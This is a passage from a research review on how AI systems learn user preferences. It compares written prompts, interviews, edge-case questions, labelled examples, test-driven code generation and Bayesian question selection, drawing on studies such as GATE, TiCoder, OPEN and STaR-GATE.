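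Stated preferences were also a poor guide in Lai and colleagues' study of writing assistance, where a system built on them did worse than even naive baselines. Interviews have the same problem, since they also collect rules that people state and then break. Asking about edge cases partly avoids it, because the user judges a specific email address instead of stating a rule. This may be why, in the email task, edge-case interviews were the only kind that clearly did better than giving the model no information.

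The drop in Li and colleagues' coverage ratings suggests that prompt writers do not notice most of this while they write. But participants answered slightly different questions before and after the test cases, first how fully the text captured their preferences and then how well it covered the issues in the examples. A reader might have described her tastes well and then met an article on a subject she had never thought about, so the drop is not purely a measure of overconfidence.

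Li and colleagues say the overconfidence showed most in the article and bread tasks, so it showed least in email, the remaining domain. Yet the written prompts did worst in email. If that is right, a user's sense of how complete a prompt is does little to reveal that one of its rules is wrong.

### Labels, rules and prompts for a comment filter

Li and colleagues gave prompt writers one attempt and no feedback. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, let people see a prompt's effects and revise the prompt. Their study did not include an interview, but it compared labels and prompts more thoroughly than the GATE experiment did.

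Thirty-seven people with no programming experience, recruited from two US universities, were asked to imagine running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each person first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", and these marks served as the test set. They then built a personal comment filter with each of three tools, in random order, spending 15 minutes on each.

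With the labelling tool, people marked more comments to train a small conventional classifier, which chose the comments it was least certain about for them to mark next. With the rule tool, they built lists of words and phrases and combined them, for instance to catch insults that also mention a political party. With the prompt tool, they described unwanted comments in plain English to GPT-4 (the November 2023 version). They could add examples, press a button that reworded the description, and see which comments the current prompt would remove.

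Wang and colleagues measured precision, the share of removed comments that the person wanted gone, and recall, the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the average difference between the prompt tool and each of the others after 15 minutes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Prompt tool compared with | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
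|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling tool | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Rule tool | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |

The prompt tool had the highest F1 because it caught more unwanted comments, but its accuracy was practically the same as that of the other tools. People had marked an average of 35 of their 100 test comments for removal, so a recall advantage of 0.205 over labelling means the prompt tool caught about seven more unwanted comments in every 100 comments. Since accuracy was about the same, it must also have removed about seven more comments that the person wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on the person. One participant would rather lose some harmless posts than see the bad ones, while another worried about ending up in an echo chamber.

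Participants also improved faster with the prompt tool, reaching 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average and after looking at only 53 comments, compared with 133 for labels and 127 for rules. After that the prompts stopped improving. Precision barely changed, because people found it easier to add another category of unwanted comment than to make an existing description more exact. Results with the other two tools started lower but kept improving slowly for the whole 15 minutes.

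People did not always find the best-scoring tool the easiest. When they had a gut feeling about comments but no clear definition, they preferred to label examples, because a prompt forced them to turn the feeling into a general description. One participant trusted the algorithm to find the pattern more than they trusted themselves. Prompts seemed easiest to people who already had a clear, general preference, such as "no violence". Rules suited people who wanted to avoid one particular topic, such as news of a bombing that had affected them. Participants showed no significant preference for any tool when asked to rank them for everyday use.

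The tools in the study differed in their models as well as in how people gave input, so some of the gap in results is probably due to the model. The labelling tool used a small classifier that learned only from what the person had marked, while the prompt tool used GPT-4, which could already recognise threats to some extent. Labels might do better if they were given to GPT-4. Several participants tried something similar by pasting misclassified comments into their prompts as examples, and four of them pasted in more than five. This didn't always work, and one participant complained that GPT-4 still kept a comment they had copied in word for word.

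### Was the GATE comparison fair to written prompts?

An obvious objection to Li and colleagues' test is that participants wrote their prompts under unusual conditions. They had five minutes to write one draft, and they couldn't see any articles or addresses, or how GPT-4 interpreted what they wrote. Normally a person tries a prompt, sees a bad result and rewords it.

The time limit in the GATE experiment may have hurt the prompt writers less than it appears. Wang and colleagues' participants had three times as long and saw the effects of every change, but still made nearly all their progress in the first five minutes. The lack of examples may have hurt the GATE prompt writers more. Wang and colleagues' participants had marked 100 comments before they wrote anything, which must have shown them what kinds of comment they would need to describe.

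The article task has a subtler imbalance. Only the interviewer was told to go for breadth, which suited the test articles. Prompt writers read that they might like some topics and not others, and that they should give as much detail as possible, which a person could take as a reason to write five sentences about a single topic such as tennis. Some of the benefit attributed to interviewing could come from the hint about breadth, which a builder could also print above an empty text box.

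Li and colleagues also wrote the email and bread tests themselves, choosing cases that would probe many different requirements. Such tests suit a method that raises unusual cases. Testing ordinary email addresses would have better reflected ordinary use, but nearly everybody would have agreed about them, so no method could have gained much.

Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's minds. If the interviewer had nudged users towards answers that GPT-4 found easy to predict, the groups would have judged the test cases differently. The share of people who said yes to each case was much the same after an interview as after writing a prompt. Participants could look back at their transcript or prompt while they judged the cases. The researchers told them to go by their intuition if it conflicted with their earlier answers, but could not verify that they did. Anyone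 who copied their earlier answers would have raised the score of the method they had used.

The article task has nine pairings of an interview type with a baseline, and the other two tasks have three each, for a total of 15 tests. If the methods didn't differ, 15 tests at the 0.05 level would still produce 0.75 false positives on average. The article result is too consistent to be explained this way, but a single significant difference elsewhere is weaker evidence than it looks.

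Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, English-speaking and American. Wang and colleagues' sample was smaller and consisted mostly of undergraduates. People who write less fluently or work in a second language might gain more from an interview because it requires less unaided writing, or they might find the questions harder to follow, but neither study shows which is the case.

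### Evidence from newer models

The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as Li and colleagues' predictor, open-ended questions still significantly beat every baseline on articles, including written prompts. There appears to be no published rerun of the GATE comparison that uses a model from 2025 or 2026, and none that lets the prompt writers revise. Later work on interviewers has often relied on simulated users. *TO-GATE* (2025), for example, trains a model to ask better clarifying questions, but it uses conversations that GPT-4 generated, and the paper warns that real people could behave differently.

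The closest recent experiment compares written prompts with people's choices rather than with interviews. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 US adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, had to spend at least a minute on the instructions, and could earn more if the agent chose well. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only a participant's 13 choices, and another received only the written instructions. Both then predicted the participant's choices on 13 new pairs.

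The choices predicted 74% of the new decisions and the prompts predicted 71%, a small but significant difference. Two past choices did as well as the average prompt. Prompts written by an AI in the same situation did about as well as the choices, which suggests that people's prompts did worse because of how they were written. A check with GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

Three percentage points on 13 decisions is less than half a decision per person, so the written prompt did only slightly worse than past choices here. The test also favoured past choices, because most of the new lotteries were slightly altered versions of the old ones, and two were the same lotteries with ten times the money at stake. In the GATE experiment, by contrast, readers labelled news stories and were then given a hand-picked set of newspaper and magazine articles. Examples are valuable when they resemble the cases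 to come, which probably explains why they beat prompts in one study and lost to interviews in the other.

About half of Ellis and Huang's participants were easier to predict from their choices, a quarter from their prompts, and for the rest it made no difference. The gap was widest for people whose choices often broke the standard theory of rational choice under risk, a pattern that is much easier for them to show than to explain. For example, such a person might take a guaranteed prize over a gamble but switch to the gamble when the chance of winning each is cut by the same proportion.

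When asked to let one of the two agents make their decisions, participants also did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one. Users who are allowed to choose between describing their preferences and demonstrating them will therefore not reliably pick the better method.

A stronger model may still follow a bad rule. When a person's prompt and past choices pointed to different answers, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the written instructions. Whether a 2026 model would reject the .edu address because of the .com rule may therefore depend on how its developer trained it.

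### When to use which

The evidence for interviewing users is strongest when their tastes cover many subjects and no suitable collection of examples exists. It comes mainly from the article result, which is relevant to a news app, a reading list or a general assistant for a new user. Most of the benefit seems to come early in the interview, so a few good questions are probably better than a long session.

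A written prompt makes sense when the user already has a clear, general preference. If the tennis reader only wants to avoid politics, she can type that in five seconds, and an interviewer would delay her. A written prompt also makes sense for moral judgements like the stolen loaf, where interviews have shown no advantage in accuracy, unless the user finds writing the paragraph harder than answering questions. Drafting the prompt with a model's help may well be better than writing it alone. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) presents a tool that improves a prompt while the user steers the changes, and the 16 people in its lab study significantly preferred the tool to fully automatic improvement.

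Labelled examples work best when real cases are available, future cases will resemble them, and the user knows what she likes when she sees it. These conditions can hold for a YouTube creator with thousands of old comments, or for anyone whose past decisions are recorded. They would also hold for the reader's app after a month, once it had recorded which articles she opened and which she skipped, though she may have skipped some only because she was busy.

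It is risky to take a user's stated rules for technical formats, such as email addresses, at face value, whether the user wrote them in a paragraph or gave them in an interview. A builder could catch mistakes like this one by having the model turn each rule into two or three borderline cases, such as a .edu address, and ask the user to judge them before the rule takes effect.

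## Which kinds of question elicit the most

No type of question elicits the most in every case. In the GATE experiment, open-ended questions had the strongest results for article preferences. On the email address task, only generated edge cases clearly did better than asking no questions. On whether it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, no type clearly did better than a user-written prompt. The ranking also depends on how the predictions are scored and which model makes them.

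Li and colleagues tested question forms against baselines such as written prompts, but they don't report a test of one form against another, which makes the forms harder to rank. They used permutation tests, which shuffle participants between two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. The results can therefore show that open-ended questions beat prompts, but not that they beat yes-or-no questions.

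### Two versions of the GATE paper

In their 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues highlight yes-or-no questions, which improved on written prompts in every domain. In the 2025 version, they instead highlight open-ended questions, which they say matched or outperformed every other method.

The two versions seem to use the same data, since both have 388 participants, the same group sizes, the same GPT-4 model and the same main measure. The 2025 version adds reruns with Mixtral and GPT-4o and describes the permutation tests, but none of the changes it describes would alter the ranking of the forms. It also drops the sentence about yes-or-no questions.

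The two claims are compatible because they compare different things. The 2023 claim covers only written prompts, and it concerns average scores, since Li and colleagues say they had too few participants to establish significance for the loaf task. The 2025 claim also covers labelled examples and active learning, but those methods were tested only on articles, so for email addresses and the loaf task "every other method" means a written prompt. "Matched" refers to the loaf task, where the test found no significant difference.

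In the preprint, interviews beat prompts by area in 7 of 10 settings, and none of the three failures involved yes-or-no questions. Open-ended questions beat prompts for articles and email addresses. Edge cases must also have beaten prompts for email addresses, because they scored above asking nothing and prompts scored below it. That leaves four settings for the three failures: open-ended questions about the loaf, edge cases about articles, edge cases about the loaf, and the unexplained tenth setting. If both versions use the same scores, edge cases therefore did no better than prompts in at least one domain.

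Neither the 2023 claim nor the 2025 claim supports a general ranking of question types. The 2025 claim is better supported for articles, where open-ended questions significantly beat all three baselines. The 2023 claim is useful to a builder who doesn't know what the test cases will look like, since yes-or-no questions never did worse than prompts on average.

### How the order changes

**Email addresses.** The significance tests don't establish that edge cases beat the other two forms, because one result can pass the 0.05 threshold and another narrowly miss it when the two are almost the same. With about 20 people in each group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could miss even a fairly large advantage for one form.

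The results for open-ended questions weaken the most when AUROC replaces *p(correct)* as the measure, so their advantage is somewhat less reliable for a news app that ranks articles than for one that needs only a rough probability for each article.

When GPT-4o made the predictions from the same transcripts, open-ended questions kept their lead for articles but fell behind for email addresses. The Mixtral rerun can't be used to rank the question types because it used only one. The paper is inconsistent about which one, giving open-ended questions in the text and yes-or-no questions in the list of conditions.

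Li and colleagues attribute the weaker email results to noisy answers. In their example, a participant said "no" when asked whether an address should contain a period after the @ sign, and GPT-4o failed to predict that the same participant would later accept user@domain.edu. The participant may have been consistent, though. A "no" to a question with "should" in it can mean that a period isn't necessary or that it isn't allowed, and only the second meaning conflicts with accepting user@domain.edu. GPT-4o apparently took it as a ban. A predictor that makes this mistake will get many cases wrong, since almost every ordinary address has a period after the @ sign.

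The example comes from a yes-or-no question, so it doesn't directly explain why open-ended questions did worse, although a predictor can also take a rule in an open-ended answer too literally.

### Why each form works where it does

An open answer can cover many cases, but the predictor has to interpret it. When the interviewer asked about numbers and capital letters in email addresses, one participant wrote, "No use of capital letters, email should be insensitive to that". The first half seems to forbid capitals, but the second half seems to mean that capitals make no difference, in which case John.Smith@example.com would be fine.

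A judgement on a concrete case is more reliable but covers less, and even several judgements can leave the reason unclear. A participant in the email task rejected user.name+alias@example.co.uk, which could have been because of the period in the name, the plus sign or the British ending. The same person later accepted user.name@123-example.com, so the period wasn't the reason. After four edge cases, the predictor still couldn't determine whether the plus sign or the ending had caused the rejection, although one direct question about plus signs would have settled it.

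A bare "yes" or "no" conveys at most one bit, even when it is a verdict on an edge case. These answers differ in how many held-out cases that bit applies to.

In an invented example, the tennis reader will judge 16 held-out articles: four about politics, three recipes, one serving lesson, two match reports and six on other subjects. She wants the recipes and the lesson but not the politics or the match reports. The predictor starts with a 0.5 probability that she wants each article. After an answer, it moves to 0.9 or 0.1 on each article the answer seems to cover.

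- The open-ended question is what she likes to read and what she avoids. She types, "Tennis and recipes. No politics."
- The yes-or-no question is whether she reads articles about politics. She says no.
- The edge case is an invented match report. She says no, and the predictor applies this to both real match reports.

| Questions asked | Articles settled correctly | Articles settled wrongly | Articles not covered | Average *p(correct)* |
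|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Edge case | 2 | 0 | 14 | 0.55 |
| Yes-or-no | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.65 |
| Open-ended, then edge case | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.75 |

The open answer does best on its own, even though it gets both match reports wrong. The edge case adds 0.05 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes after the open answer, because it then corrects a mistake instead of filling a gap. The question about politics would add nothing after the open answer, since she has already ruled politics out. This suggests starting with an open question and using edge cases to check the resulting rules. Li and colleagues couldn't test this order because each of their interviews used only one form of question.

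Suppose instead that all 16 articles are about tennis, with six lessons and ten match reports. The open answer leads the predictor to expect a yes to every article, and the average falls to 0.40, which is worse than asking nothing. Every article also gets the same probability, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. The edge case lets the predictor judge all ten match reports correctly and raises the average to 0.75. The email test was similar, with 54 strings on a single subject, and that may be why edge cases did well there and open-ended questions did well on articles.

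The example favours edge-case questions because it assumes that the predictor generalises from one match report to the others. A predictor that applied the "no" only to that article would learn almost nothing from it.

### Evidence from software

Programmers use something very like edge cases when they write tests, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every repeated number. Showing the user one of these outputs and asking whether it is right is enough to find out which they meant.

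Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder around such questions. It works as follows:

1. The user describes a function in a sentence or two.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate programs and a number of tests.
3. The system runs every test on every program.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.
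5. The user says whether the test is right, wrong or undefined (for example, because the input makes no sense).
6. The system discards the programs that conflict with the answer, and can then ask about another test.

The score for choosing a test $t$ is

$$s(t)=\frac{\min(|G_t^+|,|G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|,|G_t^-|)}$$

where $G_t^+$ is the set of remaining programs that pass the test and $G_t^-$ the set that fail it. If one program passes and two fail, the score is 1/2. If all of them pass, the score is 0, because neither answer would separate them.

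The question is worth asking because the model's proposed outputs are often wrong. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier simulation study of TiCoder, reports that the first test shown matched the intended behaviour for 61% of the problems in one benchmark and 73% in another.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the approach with 15 programmers. Each person did three short Python tasks, one with each of three assistants, and the researchers varied the order and which assistant went with which task. Every task had five candidate programs, four faulty ones from GPT-3.5 and a correct one from the benchmark. The first assistant showed all five. The second asked the participant to judge two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third showed the same test inputs but asked the participant to supply the outputs. Participants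 then picked the correct program or said that there wasn't one.

| | Programs only | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time per task (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Judging tests more than doubled the rate of correct choices, and this was the only significant difference in correctness. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the reported workload. The differences in time were not significant, so the questions didn't seem to slow people down.

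Some of the improvement came from having fewer programs to read. Participants who judged the tests correctly had three or four left, while those who were asked no questions had five. Fakhoury and colleagues had also picked tests that would catch one or two of the faulty programs, and a system in everyday use might not have such good tests. The sample was small, and the paper's table of participants lists nine academics and six people from industry, though Lahiri later described all 15 as professional developers.

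The gap between judging an output and supplying one is informative even though it wasn't significant. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from zero. Everyone correctly approved 0 as the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6, but when the third assistant hid the answer, half of the participants who saw the test wrote 3. People recognised the right answer more easily than they produced it. Similarly, a reader may recognise an article she wants without being able to describe it.

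Users can also approve a wrong answer too easily. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the model had proposed 3, participants might not have caught the error. In another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone who judged them said so, but that is only one task. A mistaken judgement in this system removes every correct program, so they recommend letting users skip a test they are unsure about.

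In a larger simulation, the correct program answered the questions in place of a user. On one benchmark of short Python problems, GPT-4's first choice of program was right 67.1% of the time without questions, 81.6% after the simulated user judged one test, and 84.8% after it supplied one output. After five questions, the figures for judging and supplying were 83.7% and 85.8%, so most of the gain came from the first question. Supplying outputs did better than judging tests here because the simulated user never made a mistake, but it did worse with real people.

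Fakhoury and colleagues report an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions when users supply outputs, but averaging the gains in their results table gives about 34. The older and weaker models gained the most, so a current model would probably gain less on problems this simple.

Cases are also useful for checking rules that people have already approved. Lahiri describes a formal rule, rated "strong" by expert reviewers, for a function that finds the elements shared by two lists. The rule required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result satisfies that rule whatever the two lists contain. Automated tests exposed the gap, and the rule was fixed by also requiring every shared element to appear in the result.

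The software results may not transfer fully to tastes. Participants in the TiCoder study were given a description of what the function should do, so they didn't have to discover a preference. The system could also check exactly which programs fit each answer by running them, while a model predicting someone's taste in articles has to guess what their verdict on one article implies about others.

### Other studies with people

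Open-ended questions draw out more varied answers, at least in creative work. *FocusGen* (2026) presents a design tool that uses language models with invented personas as a simulated focus group. In one evaluation, 23 people had an open-ended interview and 17 had a structured one, across five tasks that included logos, interiors and food. The open-ended interviews led to more diverse designs. The same was true for the simulated participants, though their designs varied less than people's, with a score of 0.14 against 0.21 for food. Open questions likely produce more variety because they let people decide for themselves which features matter. However, some of the extra variety could be noise that would not help predict what a person will choose.

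People may also give very short answers to open-ended questions. *ProCompNav* (2026) tests a system that has to find one particular object when the user's request is ambiguous. All 20 participants in one of its studies preferred yes-or-no questions to open-ended ones, and they answered the yes-or-no questions faster. Of the open-ended answers in Korean, 89.1% had three words or fewer, while simulated users wrote at length. Comparisons that use simulated users will therefore probably overstate how much open-ended questions elicit. The study measured speed and preference, so it doesn't show which kind of question leads to better choices.

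Open-ended questions may be better than choices between two options, even when the answers are short. In tests of OPEN, a method for calculating which question to ask next, open-ended questions far outperformed questions with two options when a language model made the predictions.

Open interviews and closed questions seem to complement each other for predicting survey answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares simulations of individuals built from interviews, survey answers and demographic details. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives figures for an interview study of this kind, which divided the model's accuracy by how consistently each person repeated their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means the model predicted the answers as accurately as the person repeated them. On a general social survey, the reported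 scores were 0.83 with the interview alone, 0.86 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.74 with demographic details alone. The reported score was only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make decisions instead of describing their attitudes.

The same problem may explain why no type of question stood out on the task about stealing a loaf of bread. One participant in the GATE experiment answered an open-ended question by saying that stealing is wrong but that stealing bread to survive isn't immoral. That answer covers a starving thief but not someone who takes bread back from the person who stole it, which was one of the test scenarios.

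Su and colleagues found that one-hour interviews did not improve predictions of people's answers to value-laden dilemmas. For most of the wrong predictions, the transcript contained nothing that favoured one option over the other. Some transcripts did contain related remarks, but these matched the person's actual answer less often than the majority's answer did. The same transcripts did help a model identify people's Myers-Briggs personality types. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out people's traits but not the policies by which they decide. Their 46 participants were enough to rule out improvements of more than about three percentage points, but not smaller ones.

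They recommend designing and testing the questions for the decisions to be predicted. In the loaf example, that would mean asking about particular thefts instead of a person's values in general. Li and colleagues' edge-case questions already did this and showed no clear advantage over a prompt, though the groups were small.

### Matching the form to the preference

A builder can usually combine question forms, so the table gives the one to rely on most for each kind of preference. Where the basis is an inference, none of the studies above tested that form directly against the others for that kind of preference.

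| Kind of preference | Form that suits it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes across many subjects, such as news | Open-ended questions | Evidence: they beat every baseline with GPT-4 and GPT-4o as predictors (Li and colleagues) |
| Rules for one narrow subject, such as email formats | Generated edge cases | Evidence, from small groups: the only form clearly better than asking nothing (Li and colleagues) |
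| What a program should do | Model-written tests for the user to judge | Evidence: 0.84 correct against 0.40 without questions (Fakhoury and colleagues) |
| Ideas for a new design | Open-ended questions | Evidence on variety, not on predicting choices (*FocusGen*) |
| One object among several similar ones | Yes-or-no questions | Evidence on speed and liking, not on accuracy (*ProCompNav*) |
| Moral judgements | Concrete cases close to the real decisions | Inference from the missing evidence in interview transcripts (Su and colleagues); no form beat a written prompt for the loaf |
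| A single firm exclusion, such as politics | A yes-or-no question | Inference from the worked example |
| A trade-off, such as topic against length | An edge case in which the two conflict | Inference: a general answer rarely includes the weights |
| A rule the user has already stated | Two or three borderline cases | Inference from the .edu address and from the flawed rule that experts approved (Lahiri) |

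## Choosing the next question by calculation or training

A GATE interviewer tries to ask the most informative question without calculating which one that is, and the results can be poor. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* cites PrefDisco, a 2026 benchmark in which leading models asked users about their preferences before answering a request. In 29% of attempts, the answer suited the user worse than a generic answer would have.

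A builder can keep a numerical estimate of the user's preferences and calculate which question would improve it most, or train the interviewer on interviews that turned out well. Researchers have tested one version of the calculation on real people, but they have tested the other systems below only on simulated users.

### How OPEN calculates a question

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, presented OPEN, a system in which a formula picks the question and GPT-4 puts it into words. For news articles, it works as follows:

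1. GPT-4 names ten topics that could affect which articles a person picks, such as politics, sport and cooking, and orders them from most to least likely to matter.
2. The system sets a starting estimate, called a prior, of how much weight the user gives each topic. Every weight is zero on average, which means neither liking nor dislike, and the system is most uncertain about the topics at the top of the list.
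3. The system considers every question that asks the user to choose between two articles with two topics each. It picks the question with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 puts that question into words and invents a title and a one-sentence description for each article.
5. The user picks an article, and the system adjusts the weights to fit the choice. It then returns to step 3.
6. To make predictions, GPT-4 rates real articles on the ten topics, and the system uses the weights to predict which of two articles the user will choose.

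Ten topics make 45 two-topic articles and 990 pairs of those articles, so the system can score every possible question.

To predict a choice, OPEN uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options:

$$p(a\mid a,b,\theta)=\sigma\big(\theta\cdot\phi(a)-\theta\cdot\phi(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\phi(a)$ is the list of article $a$'s ratings on the ten topics, and $\theta$ is the list of the user's weights. The article's score, $\theta\cdot\phi(a)$, is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight for that topic. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

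Suppose the tennis reader's weights are 1.5 for sport, 0.5 for cooking, 0.5 for business and −0.5 for politics. An article on what tennis players eat covers sport and cooking and scores 2. An article on a trade bill covers business and politics and scores 0. The difference is +2, so she chooses the first article with probability 0.88. The other 0.12 allows for people sometimes choosing against their usual tastes.

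Expected information gain is how much the system expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights, in bits. For a question with two options, it equals

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big],\qquad \bar p=\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a user with weights $\theta$ picks option $a$, $\bar p$ is the average of $p_\theta$ over all the weights the system still considers possible, and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the weights exactly.

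Suppose the system has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely users. The difference between the two articles is +2 for one user and −2 for the other, so they choose $a$ with probability 0.88 and 0.12 respectively. Then $\bar p$ is 0.5 and the first term is 1 bit. The second term is about 0.53 bits for either user, so the question gives about 0.47 bits of information on average.

If the difference were +2 for both users, both terms would be 0.53 and the question would have no value, because both users would probably give the same answer. If the difference were 0 for both, the system couldn't predict the answer at all, but the answer still wouldn't help it tell the two users apart. Uncertainty sampling, which Li and colleagues tried on simulated users, uses only the first term, so it would give the second question the highest possible score.

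The formula also gives a repeated question a lower score. If the reader picks $a$, the system gives the first user a probability of 0.88, and the same question would now score only 0.21 bits. A comparison of topics where the reader's preferences are less certain will probably score higher. A prompted interviewer, by contrast, moves to a new question only because of an instruction in its prompt.

In practice, there are far more than two possible users, and OPEN can't calculate the exact answer. It keeps a sample of plausible sets of weights instead. After each choice, it gives more importance to the sets that made the choice likely, then draws a new sample based on them.

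The prior gives GPT-4's ordering a lot of influence. OPEN multiplies the uncertainty about the $i$-th topic by $1.2-0.12i$. Depending on whether $i$ starts at 0 or 1, the last topic has a tenth of the first topic's uncertainty or none. If GPT-4 put sport last, OPEN would learn slowly, or never, that the tennis reader cares about it.

### What OPEN's study found

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with 39 to 48 Prolific participants per condition. Each participant answered questions for five minutes, then chose between the articles in each of 15 pairs. The researchers made the pairs at random from 30 New York Times articles on subjects from cooking to the conflict in Myanmar. The main score was the gain in accuracy over time, so, as in the GATE experiment, methods that learned quickly did better.

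The scores appear only in a bar chart, but the comparisons in the text are clear:

- OPEN's questions combined with OPEN's own predictor did best overall.
- When GPT-4 predicted from the same answers in place of OPEN's formula, the predictions were worse.
- When GPT-4 picked the pairwise questions and OPEN's formula made the predictions, the results were also worse, even though GPT-4 had the list of ten topics.
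- When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than pairwise ones, including the ones OPEN had calculated.
- When participants saw the calculated question as a list of numbers and had to look up the topics themselves, they did much worse than when GPT-4 had put it into words.

The second comparison suggests that GPT-4 was poor at working out someone's weights from a series of choices. Newer models may be better at this, judging by Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment.

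The scoring may also have helped OPEN, because it measures each method's improvement over its own starting accuracy. OPEN's prior treats liking and disliking as equally likely, so its accuracy must start close to 50%. A language model has already learned something about which articles most people prefer, so it could start higher and have less room to improve. The scoring wouldn't explain why OPEN's questions beat GPT-4's when the same formula made the predictions for both, because both started from the same kind of prior.

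OPEN's predictor can't use open-ended answers, so the study never combines the best kind of question with the best kind of prediction. To update the weights, the system needs the probability of the user's answer under each possible set of weights. The Bradley-Terry model gives this probability for "A" or "B", but not for "Tennis, mostly. I play on Saturdays and my serve is terrible." Choosing a question would also be hard, because the system would have to average over every answer a person might type.

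A builder could try using a language model to turn the user's answer into evidence about each topic, for instance that she likes sport strongly and has said nothing about politics. But the system would then need a way to set how much weight to give the model's interpretation. Handa and colleagues leave this combination to future work.

The fixed list of topics is a further limit. The serving lesson and the match report are both about sport, so their ratings and scores would be nearly the same. The system would give each about a 50% chance of being chosen however many questions it had asked, though her first answer in the worked interview would have pointed towards the lesson. The list does suit a test that mixes topics as different as cooking and foreign affairs, as the New York Times pairs did.

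Participants also ranked the ten topics by importance. Handa and colleagues converted the rankings into weights that fell either evenly or exponentially down the list, but the rankings predicted people's choices poorly, as stated priorities did in Lai and colleagues' study. The format probably explains some of the failure, because OPEN's own estimates also predicted less well when the researchers reduced them to a ranking. A ranking can't show that the first topic matters five times as much as the second, or that the user dislikes the last one.

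OPEN's predictions also take little compute. GPT-4 rates each article only once, and the same ratings work for every reader, while a GATE predictor has to reread the whole transcript for each pair of reader and article. The weights are easy to inspect, so an app could show a reader her estimated dislike of business news and let her correct it.

### Training on simulated interviews

OPEN does not change the language model, whereas in *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained the interviewer, a small open model called Mistral 7B. The tasks were everyday requests, such as advice on preparing for a job interview, and the interviewer could ask up to three questions before answering.

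The researchers had GPT-4 write 110 personas. One of them, Zara, is an astrophysicist who works at a research station in the Andes and likes sailing. They combined the personas with 550 requests that people had written, producing 25,000 combinations for training and 500 for testing. GPT-4 then wrote a reference answer for every combination, with access to the persona. For a request about a job interview, it advised Zara to check her internet connection, because an interview from a remote place will probably be online.

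Each round of training has five steps:

1. For every combination, the interviewer holds ten conversations with a simulated user, a larger model called Mixtral that has read the persona. The interviewer sees only the request.
2. The untrained Mistral model calculates how probable the reference answer is after each conversation.
3. The system keeps the conversation that makes the reference answer most probable.
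4. The interviewer writes its own answer based on that conversation.
5. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on the questions from step 3 and the answers from step 4. That copy is the interviewer in the next round, which uses different personas and requests.

The quantity to maximise is

$$J=\sum_i\sum_j \mathbb{E}_{s_{ij}}\big[\log p_{\text{base}}(g_{ij}\mid t_i,s_{ij})\big]$$

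where $t_i$ is a request, $g_{ij}$ is the reference answer to it for persona $j$, $s_{ij}$ is the conversation and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability according to the untrained model. If Zara mentions the Andes in a conversation, the sentence about her internet connection becomes more probable, and the questions that led her to mention it are more likely to end up in the training data.

After two rounds, GPT-4, which was shown the persona, preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. This figure comes from about 300 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about 2.6 percentage points. The test used only ten personas and no human participants, and GPT-4 had also written the personas and the reference answers.

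The training improved the model's use of answers more than its questions. When the original model wrote responses from the trained model's interviews, they won at most 57% of comparisons against its usual responses, and only 50% after the third round. The questions alone therefore account for a small part of the 72% win rate. A builder who plans to pass the transcript to a separate predictor, as in GATE, can expect the smaller gain.

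In the printed examples, the original model asks Zara about the job and the company's culture, then gives her standard advice. The trained model also asks about her strengths and weaknesses. She replies that she finds it hard to explain her work in non-technical terms, and the model suggests practising on a friend. The advice is better, but the simulated user made up this weakness, which isn't in Zara's persona.

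The trained model's question was also much longer, with separate parts about her background, her strengths and weaknesses, and what attracted her to the organisation. The formula for $J$ has no term for the user's effort, unlike Li and colleagues' formula, which includes $C(s)$. Simulated users will answer three questions at once, so nothing in the training discourages such questions.

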